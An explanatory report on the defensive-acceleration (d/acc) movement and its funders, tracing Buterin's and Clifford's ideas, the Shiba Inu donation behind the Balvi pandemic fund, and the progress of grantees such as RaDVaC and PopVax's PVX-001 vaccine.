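# Funders, accelerators and communities building defensive technology since 2023

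## Defensive acceleration and why it needed money of its own

Defensive acceleration is the idea that people should develop technologies that protect them, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software, faster than those that make attack easier. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave it the short name d/acc in November 2023. Since then a loose collection of donors, startup investors, nonprofits and temporary communities has taken up the idea, and some have put large sums into it. Ordinary commerce alone was unlikely to fund enough protective technology, because much of the benefit goes to people who never pay for it.

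The name comes from Buterin's essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). A month earlier, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published a manifesto in praise of technology and markets, and an online movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, was gaining followers with a similar message. Buterin agreed with much of this, but he argued that the pursuit of profit develops some kinds of technology too much and others too little, so people have to choose deliberately which ones to push. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, already called this idea "differential technology development", and Buterin acknowledged drawing on it.

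Buterin added a strong distrust of central control. In the same month, OpenAI's board had tried and failed to remove the company's chief executive, and Buterin treats the episode as a warning about plans that give a few people "extreme and opaque power" and trust them to use it well. Buterin also argues that strong defenses make decentralization easier. In this account, Switzerland could leave so much power to its cantons partly because its mountains made it hard to invade, and good defensive technology might give other societies similar protection.

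A follow-up essay, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), expands the name to "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Buterin explains the phrase by removing one part at a time. Without the defensive part, the idea becomes e/acc spread over more people, in a world where attack is still easy. Without decentralization, safety depends on a central authority that may itself be the source of the danger. Without acceleration, the idea becomes a general slowdown, which Buterin thinks would do too much harm and could not last, since whoever cheats gets ahead.

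The combination appealed to people who agreed on little else. Rob Wiblin interviewed Buterin in 2024 for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Wiblin thought the essay might be the only text that both Andreessen and a well-known account warning of AI doom had ever shared with approval.

### Four fields of defense, and a second axis

Buterin first divides defensive technology into the world of atoms and the world of bits, and then divides each of those in two.

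Physical defense is large-scale defense in the world of atoms. It includes missile shields, but Buterin considers resilient infrastructure more neglected. He argues that most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, so tools that let people live without long supply chains are defensive and of little use to an attacker. Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected during the war, is another example of resilient infrastructure.

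On the small scale it gives biological defense: air filters, cheap tests, masks, vaccines, software that searches public data for outbreaks, and far-UVC, a short-wavelength ultraviolet light that inactivates airborne germs in occupied rooms. The 2025 essay imagines how these might work together against a new virus in 2042. Within a day, a software update lets pocket air testers detect it, and within weeks any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from open instructions. Filtered air has already slowed the spread so much that the outbreak ends once about 60% of people wear a mask when their tester alerts them and stay home when they test positive. Nobody is ordered to do anything, which matters to Buterin as much as the small number of deaths.

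In the world of bits, Buterin divides defense by whether reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defense covers cases where they can, such as a thief breaking into a digital wallet. It includes hardened operating systems, secure chips in phones, and zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets a person prove a fact without revealing anything else (that they hold a valid passport, say, without showing whose it is). Information defense covers cases where people dispute who is attacking whom, such as a misleading claim or a doubtful investment. Buterin's favorite example is Community Notes, the system on Twitter that attaches a correction to a post when users from opposing political camps rate the correction as helpful. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, are also a form of information defense.

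The 2025 essay added a second axis, "survive and thrive", to the four fields. Buterin argued that the science that keeps people alive often also helps them flourish. Compact imaging devices like those the company Openwater is building could find tiny blood clots and also read brain activity for a brain-computer interface. If viruses that linger in the body contribute to Alzheimer's disease as well as Long Covid, which Buterin treats as a hypothesis, then research on pandemics is also research on aging. The new axis gave neurotechnology and longevity a place inside d/acc. Devcon (2024), the Ethereum developers' conference, had already listed "neurotech/longevity" beside biological defense and crypto security in the program for its one-day d/acc summit in November 2024, two months before the essay appeared.

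This widening makes it harder to tell from the label what a funder is doing. The *d/acc Market Map* (2026), by Kevin Owocki of Gitcoin, a platform that channels donations to open-source projects, charts the whole field. Its "thrive" half includes community land trusts, software for managing a group's treasury, and services that stream payments by the second. A donor could support any of these in the name of d/acc without making anyone safer from a pandemic. Owocki also judges that the digital side of the map is fairly mature while physical protection, including biosecurity, lags behind. Gitcoin's own products appear on the digital side, so Owocki has an interest in how the map looks, but the judgment about the physical side doesn't benefit Gitcoin.

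### A version without decentralization

In May 2024 Matt Clifford announced a program for founders under a slightly different name, def/acc. He had helped set up the UK's AI Safety Institute and had returned to Entrepreneurs First, a startup investor. *Introducing def/acc at EF* (Clifford, 2024) describes two ways to deal with a dangerous technology. One is to "blunt the spear" by banning or regulating it, and the other is to "strengthen the shield" by building better protection. Def/acc takes the second approach, through companies.

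Clifford recommends and quotes Buterin's essay without mentioning any difference between their views, but they judge technologies by different criteria. Clifford's first example is missile defense. Suppose a company builds an interceptor with secret software and sells it only to a national government. The interceptor is good def/acc because it protects people, but it falls short of d/acc because they must rely on a central authority and a design that no outsider can inspect. Buterin would still count it as defensive technology, since his 2023 essay lists missile shields, but his 2025 essay describes closed-source norms in biotechnology as a mild and overlooked form of central control.

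In practice people mix the two. Wiblin told listeners that Clifford's program was for the same technologies that excited Buterin. Def/acc's focus has also shifted since its launch. The 2024 announcement covered pandemics, cybercrime and nuclear war as well as AI, but Clifford later described the program on a personal website as being for founders whose companies would "make a future with powerful AI go well".

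### Who pays for clean air

Economists usually call something a public good if it is non-rivalrous and non-excludable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* explains. A good is non-rivalrous if one person's use leaves no less for others, as with music but not rice. It is non-excludable if nobody can keep others from enjoying it. If Bob pays for a streetlight, he cannot stop his neighbor Sally from walking home in its light, so she has little reason to contribute. If everyone on the street reasons this way, nobody pays for a light, which is known as the free rider problem.

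Clean indoor air works in much the same way. Suppose a grocer installs good filters and far-UVC lamps, and pays for the equipment, electricity and upkeep. Some customers who would have caught the flu in the shop stay well without knowing why. The people they would have infected, directly or through others, also stay well, and most of them have never been inside the shop. The grocer could in principle charge for entry, so the air in the shop is not a pure public good, but nobody can charge people elsewhere for the infections they avoided. The grocer recovers only a little of the benefit, perhaps through fewer staff sick days, and so has a financial reason to spend only a little on clean air.

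The difficulty remains even when protection is cheap. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that better ventilation in schools would cost around $10 per student per year, less than 0.1% of what public schools spend on each student. It cites a 2022 study in which test scores were 0.11 standard deviations lower when the typical daily peak of carbon dioxide, a sign of stale air, was one standard deviation higher. The study does not cover infections, so it captures only part of the benefit. The school pays the full cost, but the benefits go to students, their families and their future employers.

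Buterin uses the term "public good" more loosely than textbooks do, for projects that are valuable to very large numbers of people and have no obvious business model. Most defensive technology fits that description at least partly, including some products that companies sell. Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, made this point in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023), two days after the first essay came out. Nielsen observed that the makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and that the world might have been better off in the long run if they had earned ten times the profit. Nielsen liked the essay but thought it left open a central question of how the market should change so that safety is profitable. Nielsen suspected that appealing to builders' values would not be enough.

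Taxation is the usual solution to free riding. Nothing in d/acc forbids it, but people who want protection that does not depend on central authorities have a reason to look for other funding. Buterin's preference for open designs also removes some of what a company could charge for. The remaining sources of money are donors and investors who believe that customers will pay for at least some kinds of protection.

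### Four ways of paying

The simplest kind of funding is a grant, a gift for a stated purpose. The funder takes no shares and expects no repayment, but can attach conditions. Balvi, a pandemic defense fund made from donated tokens, has required the projects it supports to be open source. Grantees therefore have to let competitors copy their work, which makes it harder to live off sales later. But Buterin reports that several Balvi grantees have built successful businesses.

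Startup investors want ownership in return for their money. In Clifford's program, founders received a stipend while they looked for an idea and a partner. Entrepreneurs First then had the option to invest $125,000 for 8% of the new company, plus another $125,000 under a contract that later converts into shares. This is pre-seed investment, the first outside money a startup gets, usually before it has anything to sell. The investor makes a profit only if the company grows valuable, so the founders need to find someone who will pay for protection. Software that keeps intruders out of a bank fits that requirement much better than clean air for strangers across town.

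Some technical work is too large for a single grant to a university laboratory and too unprofitable for a startup. Donors have begun to fund such work through focused research organizations, which are nonprofits with a full-time team and an end date. The donors give up any financial return, and in exchange the team commits to producing one tool, dataset or technology and releasing it as a public good.

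The last form is the gathering, which ranges from a one-day summit to a pop-up city, where a chosen community lives and works together for weeks or months. Sponsors cover part of the cost, and participants give their time and often pay for their own travel and lodging. The return is the hardest of the four to measure. People meet, and some may later start something together. After the d/acc day at Devcon, Buterin wrote that people from distant fields seemed to enjoy learning about one another's work, but this is one participant's impression and doesn't cover what any of them did afterward.

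### What to ask of each

Several of these organizations are older than the d/acc label, so d/acc shouldn't be credited with everything its supporters have paid for. *Matthew Clifford MBE*, a short biography from the British think tank IPPR, dates Entrepreneurs First to 2011. Balvi grew out of a cryptocurrency windfall in 2021, and Zuzalu, the first pop-up city in this report, took place some months before the essay. Buterin used Balvi's existing grants to illustrate what biological defense meant, so in that case the label described work that was already funded.

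An account of this funding should distinguish what the money funded from what advanced as a result. It should name projects, amounts and terms, since a total alone shows little about what the money bought. If a donor buys air monitors for a hundred schools, the donor has funded monitors, and the advance, if there is one, is cleaner air or fewer sick children. Owocki and Schmachtenberger (2026), themselves committed supporters, see a gap between funding and results. They write in *The d/acc Ecosystem* that the movement needs vetting as well as capital, so that funders can tell which projects actually reduce harm.

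A grant's benefit has to be compared with the alternatives. The schools might have bought the monitors anyway, or another funder might have paid for them. The same money might also have prevented more illness if spent on filters. Few funders publish enough to settle these questions, and nobody can settle them yet for a technology that is still years from use. But it is often possible to get a partial answer by checking whether the project had other backers, whether it began before the money arrived, and how similar projects fared without such funding.

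## Balvi, a pandemic defense fund made from donated tokens

Balvi is a fund for pandemic research that Vitalik Buterin co-founded in January 2022, almost two years before he introduced the name d/acc. It started with $100 million from donated Shiba Inu cryptocurrency tokens, and the money passed through an Indian Covid relief charity before reaching the fund.

### A gift nobody asked for

In August 2020 someone using the name Ryoshi created Shiba Inu, a "meme coin", or cryptocurrency whose price depends largely on jokes and publicity. Ryoshi gave half the coins to Buterin, who had not asked for them. *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?* (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021) quotes Ryoshi's explanation that "there is no greatness without vulnerability". Ryoshi thought the coin would survive as long as Buterin chose not to sell. The gift also let promoters advertise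 that a famous programmer owned half the supply.

By May 2021 speculators had pushed the price of Shiba Inu so high that Buterin's coins were worth billions of dollars on paper, and he wanted to get rid of them before the bubble burst. Malwa (2026) retells Buterin's account in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI...*. To access the coins, Buterin phoned his stepmother in Canada and asked her to read out a 78-digit number kept in his closet, which he added to another 78-digit number on paper in his backpack. He sold what he could and gave $50 million to the charity evaluator GiveWell. He also "burned" most of the Shiba (90%, according to Haig in *Vitalik and CryptoRelief Mobilize $100M To Combat Future Pandemics*) by sending it to an address that nobody can open. He divided the rest between the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI and other existential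 risks, and a charity called CryptoRelief.

Sandeep Nailwal, a co-founder of the blockchain company Polygon, launched CryptoRelief in April 2021 to help India through a wave of Covid that was killing more than 4,000 people a day. By mid-May it had given out about $1.4 million worth of supplies. Buterin then sent it more than 50 trillion Shiba coins and some other meme coins, worth about $1.2 billion in total according to McGregor and colleagues.

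### What the coins would fetch

That figure is a paper value, calculated by multiplying the number of coins by the latest price, which comes from fairly small trades. Anyone who sells a very large amount soon runs out of buyers at that price and has to accept lower offers.

Suppose a charity receives 100,000 coins when the last one sold for $1, so the gift is worth $100,000 on paper. Buyers have placed these offers:

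| Price offered per coin | Coins wanted | Cash for the charity |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 10,000 | $10,000 |
| $0.80 | 20,000 | $16,000 |
| $0.50 | 30,000 | $15,000 |
| $0.20 | 40,000 | $8,000 |

The charity sells everything for $49,000, less than half the paper value. The last buyers pay only 20 cents, so everyone else who holds the coin has lost 80% on paper. The charity could raise more by selling slowly as new buyers arrive, but the coin might go out of fashion in the meantime.

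Shiba's price fell by a third after the gift. Kris Marszalek, head of the exchange Crypto.com, told McGregor and colleagues that the market was too thin to absorb 50 trillion coins and that the charity should sell gradually. CryptoRelief also promised not to harm small investors in Shiba. Selling gradually probably suited both the investors and Covid patients, though those who needed oxygen that month could not wait for a better price.

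In early 2023 DL News, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that CryptoRelief had received $463.9 million for coins with a paper value of $1.02 billion, or about 45 cents on the dollar. That paper value is lower than the $1.2 billion estimate, perhaps because the price was moving so quickly. The sales raised far more than Buterin had expected. He thought the Future of Life Institute would get between $10 million and $25 million for its half, but it got around $500 million, about 20 times his upper figure.

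The cash came from people who bought Shiba coins while CryptoRelief was selling them. Many of these buyers presumably hoped to make money, and they had no say in how the charity used the cash. Buterin contributed by giving up coins he could have sold for himself.

### The first $100 million, and the second

In January 2022 Nailwal and Buterin announced that CryptoRelief would return $100 million to Buterin, who would spend it on Covid research and relief around the world. CoinDesk's *Buterin to Use Returned $100M From SHIB Donation for COVID Projects Worldwide* (2022) quotes Nailwal's reasons, which were mostly legal. Indian law limited how the charity could use the money, which had come from abroad, and Nailwal, as an Indian citizen, had to be "extra cautious" about each project. Buterin, who is not Indian, could move faster. He set up Balvi to spend the returned money, and said its projects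 would be riskier than CryptoRelief's and would benefit Indians as well as others.

The $100 million came in USDC, a stablecoin whose issuer aims to keep each coin worth one dollar. After that, a fall in the price of Shiba could not shrink Balvi's budget.

CryptoRelief kept the rest of the cash for India and spent it slowly. DL News found that it had made no donations between July 2022 and the end of January 2023. Hours after answering the site's questions, Nailwal announced that the remaining $274 million would go toward improving Indian healthcare.

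Some of it went to Buterin's projects instead. In June 2023 Buterin and Nailwal announced another $100 million to continue the work started with the first $100 million, which they thought was valuable and needed follow-up grants. According to Haig, $90 million of this came from the Shiba money and $10 million from Buterin personally. Haig also reports that CryptoRelief still had more than $200 million for India. This seems inconsistent with the January figure, since $274 million minus $90 million is $184 million, though the $90 million may not have left the account yet. The announcement promised money to projects, so it is also unclear how much of the second $100 million went through Balvi.

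Buterin's research projects received or were due to receive $190 million, about 41% of the $463.9 million that CryptoRelief raised. This was a large change of purpose for a gift made to relieve an emergency in one country, although Buterin himself had given the coins, and vaccines or cleaner air could help India too.

### How Balvi chooses

Buterin, the fund's founder, directs it with advice from scientists. DL News describes Balvi as run by volunteers in Singapore, and Buterin thanks "Balvi volunteers" for comments on a draft of his 2025 essay *d/acc*.

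The fund made grants quickly at first. By September 2022, less than eight months after the announcement, Buterin had posted a second list of grants on Twitter. MillionMiner's *Vitalik Buterin's fund donates 15m in USD to airborne pathogen research* (2023) reports that these first two rounds gave over $15 million to more than ten projects, with $5.3 million for the largest.

Buterin said he wanted "higher-risk higher-reward" projects. If ten proposals cost $1 million each, and nine will probably fail but the tenth might lead to a vaccine that stops infection altogether, funding all ten could easily be a good bet. But an official spending public money may have to explain nine failures before anyone sees the success, and may prefer something safer. Buterin could fund such projects because he did not have to explain failures to anyone.

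Buterin was also looking for valuable work that nobody else would pay for. In an interview described in Molecule's *Vitalik Buterin on decentralized science, aging, AI and scientific progress*, he named the underfunding of public goods as one of the things that hold science back. He said Balvi was trying to cover everything from detecting Covid to treating it.

Balvi's main condition is openness. Haig reports that projects had to publish as much of their research as was viable, which leaves room for exceptions. This is fairly simple with a university. BestColleges' *Ethereum Founder Donates $15M in Cryptocurrency to UC San Diego* reported that all the research funded by Balvi's $15 million gift to the University of California San Diego would be public.

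In October 2024 Kanro, another of Buterin's funds, agreed to give $20 million to Varro, an American company developing sensors for airborne viruses. Kanro takes no shares, and in return Varro makes its technology open source. Varro holds an exclusive license to that technology from Washington University in St. Louis, but didn't explain in its press release what rights a rival manufacturer would have. This matters because a published design is of limited use to a manufacturer that can't legally build it.

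### Four priorities

Buterin focused on air because of the Covid pandemic. In the 2025 essay he complains that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne. If he is right, officials neglected the main route of infection in their advice and funding, and a private donor could do a lot of good there. Cleaner air also works against a new virus before anyone has identified it, and it doesn't rely on people changing their behavior. Buterin wanted to fund ventilation, fine-particle filters and ultraviolet light, and compared this to ending cholera through clean water.

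The comparison with water is persuasive about health but less so about money. A water company can treat a whole city's supply and bill every household, whereas building owners have to clean air room by room and get only a small part of the benefit. Research can make the equipment cheaper, but someone still has to persuade owners to install it.

Balvi's second priority is vaccines, especially open ones. Buterin argues that secrecy has damaged public trust in vaccines and that compulsory vaccination caused a political backlash that could last for decades. If a vaccine's recipe is public, independent scientists can examine it and manufacturers in poorer countries can copy it. Independent review should increase trust, though perhaps less among people who don't listen to scientists. Balvi also supported RaDVaC, an open-source project working on nasal vaccines and "sterilizing" vaccines, which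 prevent infection as well as illness.

Long Covid, in which symptoms last for months or years after an infection, is a less obvious choice for a defense fund because most of the research aims to treat people who are already ill. Buterin is interested partly because of the hypothesis that lingering viruses also contribute to Alzheimer's disease. JCVI, an American genomics institute, lists Kanro among the donors to a consortium in which dozens of institutions share samples and ideas to study the biological causes of Long Covid.

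The last priority is early detection, with sensors like the pocket air testers in Buterin's 2042 scenario. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin pledges millions for COVID-19, future pandemic research* reports that Buterin wanted public health measures that respect people's rights and are widely accessible. Cheap sensors would fit that description well. But they do little unless someone acts on the warning, and a person who would lose a day's pay by staying home may ignore it.

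### What outsiders can check

When Buterin announced Balvi, he published the address of its cryptocurrency wallet so that anyone could track its spending. Balvi is unusually open in that anyone can see the date and amount of every payment without waiting for an annual report. But the blockchain doesn't show who owns the receiving wallet or what the payment was for, and the trail ends when somebody exchanges the coins for dollars and sends the money to a university.

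DL News tried to trace Balvi's spending in early 2023. Balvi had declared $38.4 million in grants on Twitter and its wallet held less than $4 million, which left more than $57 million of the original $100 million unaccounted for. Balvi may have moved the money to another account or promised it to projects it had not yet announced. The San Diego grant could be an example, since a professor there was celebrating the new institute on Twitter in March 2023. The gap is therefore not evidence of misuse, but it shows that a public wallet is a poor substitute for financial accounts. Buterin did not reply to the site's questions.

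DL News had a list of 60 organizations that were supposed to have received $58 million from the charity CryptoRelief. Reporters traced 57 of them, and all 57 confirmed receiving their share.

Balvi and Kanro had distributed over $400 million by October 2024, "with a focus on low- and lower-middle-income countries", according to a press release from Varro. The two contributions of 2022 and 2023 come to only $200 million. The rest may be other money that Buterin put into Kanro, or the total may include CryptoRelief's spending in India, which would explain the focus on poorer countries. The release includes no breakdown, and it isn't an independent source, because one of the two funds had just promised Varro $20 million.

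Even a complete list of Balvi's grants would not show which proposals the fund rejected, whether an adviser had ties to a successful applicant, or how many projects met their goals.

### One donor deciding

Speed mattered more to Balvi than it does to most charities. In early 2022 people were still dying of Covid in large numbers, and research that took two years to get approval would have arrived too late for many of them. A single donor can also support unglamorous work, such as improving an air filter, that might easily lose a popularity contest. Buterin accepts that quadratic funding, a method he helped develop, can become such a contest. In quadratic funding, a matching fund favors projects with many small donors over those with a few large ones, and projects that the public sees can do well while those in the background get nothing.

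But Buterin's own arguments also count against Balvi. In the 2025 essay he warns that central planning hands control to an elite who may abuse it, and he calls decentralized funding of public goods essential to d/acc. He takes seriously the complaint that such funding lacks rigor and favors insiders. He also thinks people are bad at judging how much good a project does overall, which a donor has to do when choosing between nasal vaccines and air filters. He cites a study in which people offered about $80 to save birds whether there were 2,000 or 200,000 of them. Under his proposed remedy, deep funding, jurors compare two projects at a time and AI models extend their answers to thousands of other comparisons.

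Balvi could be more accountable and keep most of its speed by deciding in a week and publishing its reasons a year later, along with what each project achieved. American private foundations already have to list their grants in a public tax return every year, and this doesn't stop them from making risky ones. Reporting failures would be particularly useful for a fund that looks for long shots, because other donors could avoid paying for the same mistakes.

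Dependence on token prices is a smaller problem for Balvi than it first appears, because the fund held its first $100 million in a stablecoin and could plan around it. Future funding is the risk, since large gifts of cryptocurrency tend to arrive when prices are high, whereas a pandemic can start at any time. A vaccine trial that loses its funding halfway through may be worth very little.

### Balvi and Kanro since 2024

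Buterin's stated aims have widened from Covid to airborne disease in general. In early 2025 he sold meme coins that others had given him and put the proceeds, over $900,000, into Kanro. Benzinga's *Changpeng Zhao drops 10 million in BNB on Vitalik Buterin's biotech charity* reports a larger gift that year to Buterin's open-source biotechnology work. Zhao, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, gave $10 million in BNB, a token whose price floats. Buterin thanked him for helping to protect people from airborne diseases, but the report doesn't specify which fund received the money.

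Neither gift shows how much Balvi itself has left, and the balance from early 2023 is out of date. In March 2026 the founder of PopVax, an Indian company developing an open-source Covid vaccine, publicly thanked Balvi for its past support, according to Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik backs PopVax's open source Covid vaccine push*. This isn't evidence of a new grant, but it does show that a project Balvi had backed was still moving toward human trials four years after the fund began.

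## What Balvi's grantees achieved

On August 31, 2026, a nurse in Melbourne gave the first human volunteer a dose of PVX-001, a Covid vaccine that Balvi helped fund. PopVax, the Indian company that developed it, reached this point after almost five years of work. Balvi's other main grants went to a do-it-yourself nasal vaccine, germicidal light, air filters for schools, outbreak detection and research on Long Covid. Neither vaccine project has an approved product yet, and the clean air projects have produced much better evidence about particles in the air than about how many people fall ill.

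### RaDVaC's nasal vaccine

In May 2022 Balvi gave $2.5 million to RaDVaC, the Rapid Deployment Vaccine Collaborative, a group of scientists who design vaccines that a small laboratory can make. ACX Grants, a program run by the blogger Scott Alexander, had awarded the group $100,000 five months earlier, according to EncycloSearch's *Rapid Deployment Vaccine Collaborative*.

RaDVaC's early vaccines contain peptides, short fragments of viral protein. The fragments can't infect anyone, but they may teach the immune system to recognize the whole virus. The scientists pack the peptides into tiny particles made from cheap, easily bought materials, and people spray the mixture into their noses. The coronavirus usually enters through the nose, so a strong immune response there might prevent infection. Vice's *Scientists Just Released a DIY Coronavirus Vaccine Under a Creative Commons License* reported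 that the group applied for no patents and let anyone copy or alter its instructions.

The evidence that these vaccines work is thin. Some RaDVaC members took early versions, and four of them gave blood, saliva and nasal samples over several months. Some results were encouraging and others conflicted. Most members later received ordinary Covid vaccines too, which made it hard to tell which vaccine had produced their antibodies. To get around this, RaDVaC designed a twelfth version around a fragment found only in the Omicron variant, which the commercial vaccines of the time lacked. Any antibodies members developed to that fragment must have come from this version or an Omicron infection. Even so, antibodies in a few people don't show that a vaccine prevents disease.

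RaDVaC also proposed a "step-up challenge trial", in which researchers would deliberately expose vaccinated volunteers to several related viruses, some more dangerous than others. Such a trial could test whether one vaccine protects against a whole family of viruses, and it would need far fewer people than a trial that waits for natural infections. An ethics committee would have to approve the more dangerous exposures. So far RaDVaC has mainly produced a series of published designs.

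### How PopVax's vaccine works

PopVax makes RNA vaccines, the type that Pfizer and Moderna made famous during the pandemic. Soham Sankaran, a computer scientist with little background in biology, founded the company in late 2021, partly because India went for years without boosters matched to the Delta and Omicron variants.

To make a protein, a cell copies part of its DNA into messenger RNA (mRNA), which molecular machines called ribosomes read to build the protein. An RNA vaccine supplies RNA from outside, so for a short time the body's cells make a harmless piece of a virus. The immune system attacks that piece and remembers it.

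Bare RNA falls apart quickly, and cells rarely take it in. Manufacturers therefore wrap it in a lipid nanoparticle, a fatty particle about a ten-thousandth of a millimeter wide. A cell takes the particle into a small pouch, which then turns acidic. The acid gives some of the fats an electric charge, which helps them break open the pouch and release the RNA. PopVax designed its own fat for this purpose and says its particles can be stored in a refrigerator.

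Most Covid RNA vaccines carry instructions for the spike protein on the surface of the virus. PVX-001 uses only the part of the spike that binds to human cells, attached to another protein that assembles itself into a ball. *PopVax Goes Clinical* (Sankaran, 2026) explains that B cells, which make antibodies, have many receptors on their surface, and a ball covered with copies of that part of the spike can pull several receptors together at once. The cells then respond more strongly, and their antibodies often work against more variants.

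Vaccine makers already use such balls, called virus-like particles, against human papillomavirus and malaria. But they are hard to manufacture, and Sankaran writes that one of Merck's papillomavirus vaccines can take four years to make. PopVax makes only the RNA and its wrapping, which takes a week, and the body then assembles the particles. If a new variant appears, the company can change the RNA sequence and keep the rest of the process much the same.

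In mice, PVX-001's design produced over 20 times the level of neutralizing antibodies that an approved Covid vaccine did at the same RNA dose. Researchers measure this level by diluting blood serum until it no longer stops the virus from infecting cells. A mouse whose serum works when diluted up to 2,000 times has 20 times the level of one whose serum works only up to 100 times. It isn't necessarily 20 times less likely to get sick, because protection usually levels off once antibodies are plentiful.

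The mice also made antibodies that neutralized the Gamma, Lambda and first Omicron variants, although the vaccine was based on the original virus. The sequence from the approved vaccine did not do this at the same dose. These are the company's own results. Laboratory mice have never had Covid, while most adults in 2026 have been infected, vaccinated or both, so a new vaccine has less room to improve their immunity.

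PopVax's stated goal has also narrowed. Built In's *PopVax*, a company profile from when the team had 30 researchers and managers, describes a vaccine intended to protect against every virus in the group that includes SARS and Covid, and against more distant relatives such as MERS. Sankaran now describes PVX-001 as protection against future variants of the Covid virus. This is still ambitious but much easier to test, since MERS is too rare for an ordinary trial.

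### What "open source" means for a vaccine

Open-source software comes with its source code and a license to reuse it. The closest thing to source code in an RNA vaccine is the RNA sequence, which is perhaps a few thousand letters long. A manufacturer also needs legal permission and must know which fats to use and in what proportions, how to mix and purify everything, and which tests show that a batch is safe.

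PopVax has promised to release design and manufacturing details after its first human trial ends. It has also promised that, from then on, it won't enforce its intellectual property against people making vaccines for any betacoronavirus, the branch of the coronavirus family that includes Covid, SARS and MERS. *More Trials, More Results—and an Open Source mRNA Vax* (Bastian, 2026) quotes the pledge, which is clearer about rivals' rights than Varro's promise to open up its virus sensor. A company copying PVX-001 might still need permission from other firms that own patents on RNA technology.

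PopVax keeps its rights over everything except the Covid vaccine. KnowMade's *Emerging Therapeutic mRNA Innovators Revealed by Patent Monitoring* describes a growing set of PopVax patents on delivery, RNA designs and vaccines with several targets. PopVax plans to use the same technology against rabies, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, and it can charge for those products or stop others from copying them. Giving away the Covid vaccine may help its business, because a successful trial would show investors that the underlying technology is safe in people.

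The Texas Children's Center for Vaccine Development developed an earlier open-source Covid vaccine. Devex's *How a Texas team created the first open source COVID-19 shot* reports that the team published every aspect of it, and that the manufacturer decided how to run trials and seek authorization. The vaccine used a protein grown in yeast, an old method already familiar to many manufacturers. Fewer factories can make RNA vaccines, so fewer companies could use PopVax's instructions at first. A regulator would probably also ask each new manufacturer for evidence that its version matches the original.

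An open design makes the later stages of testing harder to fund. If one company paid for a trial of 10,000 people and proved that PVX-001 works, its competitors could sell the same design without having paid for the trial, and the trial's results would help them win approval from regulators. Governments and donors don't need to recover the cost from sales, but somebody has to persuade them to pay.

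### From Hyderabad to Melbourne

In November 2024 PopVax announced that the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases would sponsor and run the first human trial of its Covid vaccine. The trial was due to start in early 2025 as part of Project NextGen, a US government program to develop better Covid vaccines and treatments. The trial never went ahead, and according to Bastian the incoming administration apparently cancelled it. In August 2025 that administration ended 22 other RNA vaccine projects, according to BioSpace's *HHS Freezes Vaxart's Oral COVID-19 Vaccine, Again*.

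PopVax moved the trial to Australia instead. By March 2026 it had made the trial batch of PVX-001 at its own plant in Hyderabad, and Buterin wrote in response that the d/acc roadmap was "shipping", according to Live Bitcoin News. The first injections followed in August, about a year and a half after the planned American start.

The Melbourne trial is a Phase I trial, the first of three stages a new vaccine normally goes through. Phase I tests safety in a few dozen people, Phase II tests doses and immune responses in hundreds, and Phase III tests protection against disease in thousands. PopVax plans to enroll 36 healthy adults, monitor them for side effects, and measure how well their antibodies neutralize several variants. By October 6 it had vaccinated 14 of them and reported no serious adverse events.

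That is good news, but testing 14 people can reveal only very common problems. If the vaccine seriously harmed one person in ten, there would be a 23% chance of seeing no such harm among 14 people (0.9 to the power of 14). With all 36 volunteers, the chance falls to about 2%. A trial of this size would almost certainly miss a harm that affects one person in 10,000, and that rate would matter a great deal for a vaccine given to millions.

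Other new Covid vaccines are much further along. PLOS Blogs' *A Bumper Month of Clinical Trial News (NextGen Covid Vax Update)* (2026) reports that VLP Therapeutics, which has support from the Japanese government, recruited over 10,000 people for Phase III trials of an RNA vaccine that copies itself inside cells. Vaxart has enrolled 5,400 people to test a vaccine tablet. Kostaive, another self-copying RNA vaccine, is already approved in Japan, Europe and the UK. PopVax also isn't the only Indian company trying to avoid freezers. *India ramps up Disease X preparedness with $8.9 million funding boost*, from CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemics, describes Immunoscript's freezer-free RNA vaccine.

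Some early trials of broad coronavirus vaccines have also had weak results. A British vaccine produced immune responses that its developers called "modest and variable" in a 39-person trial, and a French one may need a second dose or an added ingredient to work well. PVX-001 uses different technology, so it may do better, but results in mice don't reliably predict whether it will.

PopVax has also fallen behind its own timetable. In late 2024 it intended to start five clinical trials within two years, but by October 2026 it had started only one. The lost American trial explains some of the delay. The company now hopes to start trials of vaccines for rabies, hepatitis C, tuberculosis and Strep A over the next two years.

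### Who paid for PopVax

The Gates Foundation was the first to fund PopVax. Its grant record, *PopVax Private Limited* (2021), lists $100,000 for seven months of work on a Covid RNA vaccine. The vaccine was meant to stay stable in an ordinary refrigerator, because many poorer countries have few ultracold freezers. Sankaran remembers the grant as a bet that nobody else thought was a good idea. Sankaran also pitched the project to Buterin and the Balvi team, while every Indian investor politely turned it down.

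PopVax says its Covid vaccine received $20 million from Balvi and the Gates Foundation together, but doesn't give the split. Balvi probably paid most of it. The Gates Foundation's *PopVax Private Limited* (2023) records the foundation's other listed grant to the company, $1.15 million for cheaper manufacturing and better heat stability. If the foundation contributed only its two listed grants, which total $1.25 million, Balvi gave the remaining $18.75 million. But the foundation may have made other payments, and PopVax may not count the second grant toward the $20 million.

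Another $6 million came from the Gates Foundation, from Renaissance Philanthropy, which runs science funds for donors, and from BARDA, the US government's agency for medical emergencies. This money supports PopVax's general technology and its vaccines for other diseases. It probably includes the $2 million prize, described in BioSpectrum India's *Hyderabad-based PopVax wins $2 M to accelerate development of influenza vaccine* (2025), for a flu vaccine that people would take through a dissolving skin patch.

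PopVax then raised over $7.5 million in its first sale of shares to outside investors. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, invested alongside several individuals. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, advised Good Ventures. Sankaran publicly thanked both organizations, but this doesn't necessarily mean Coefficient Giving made a separate grant.

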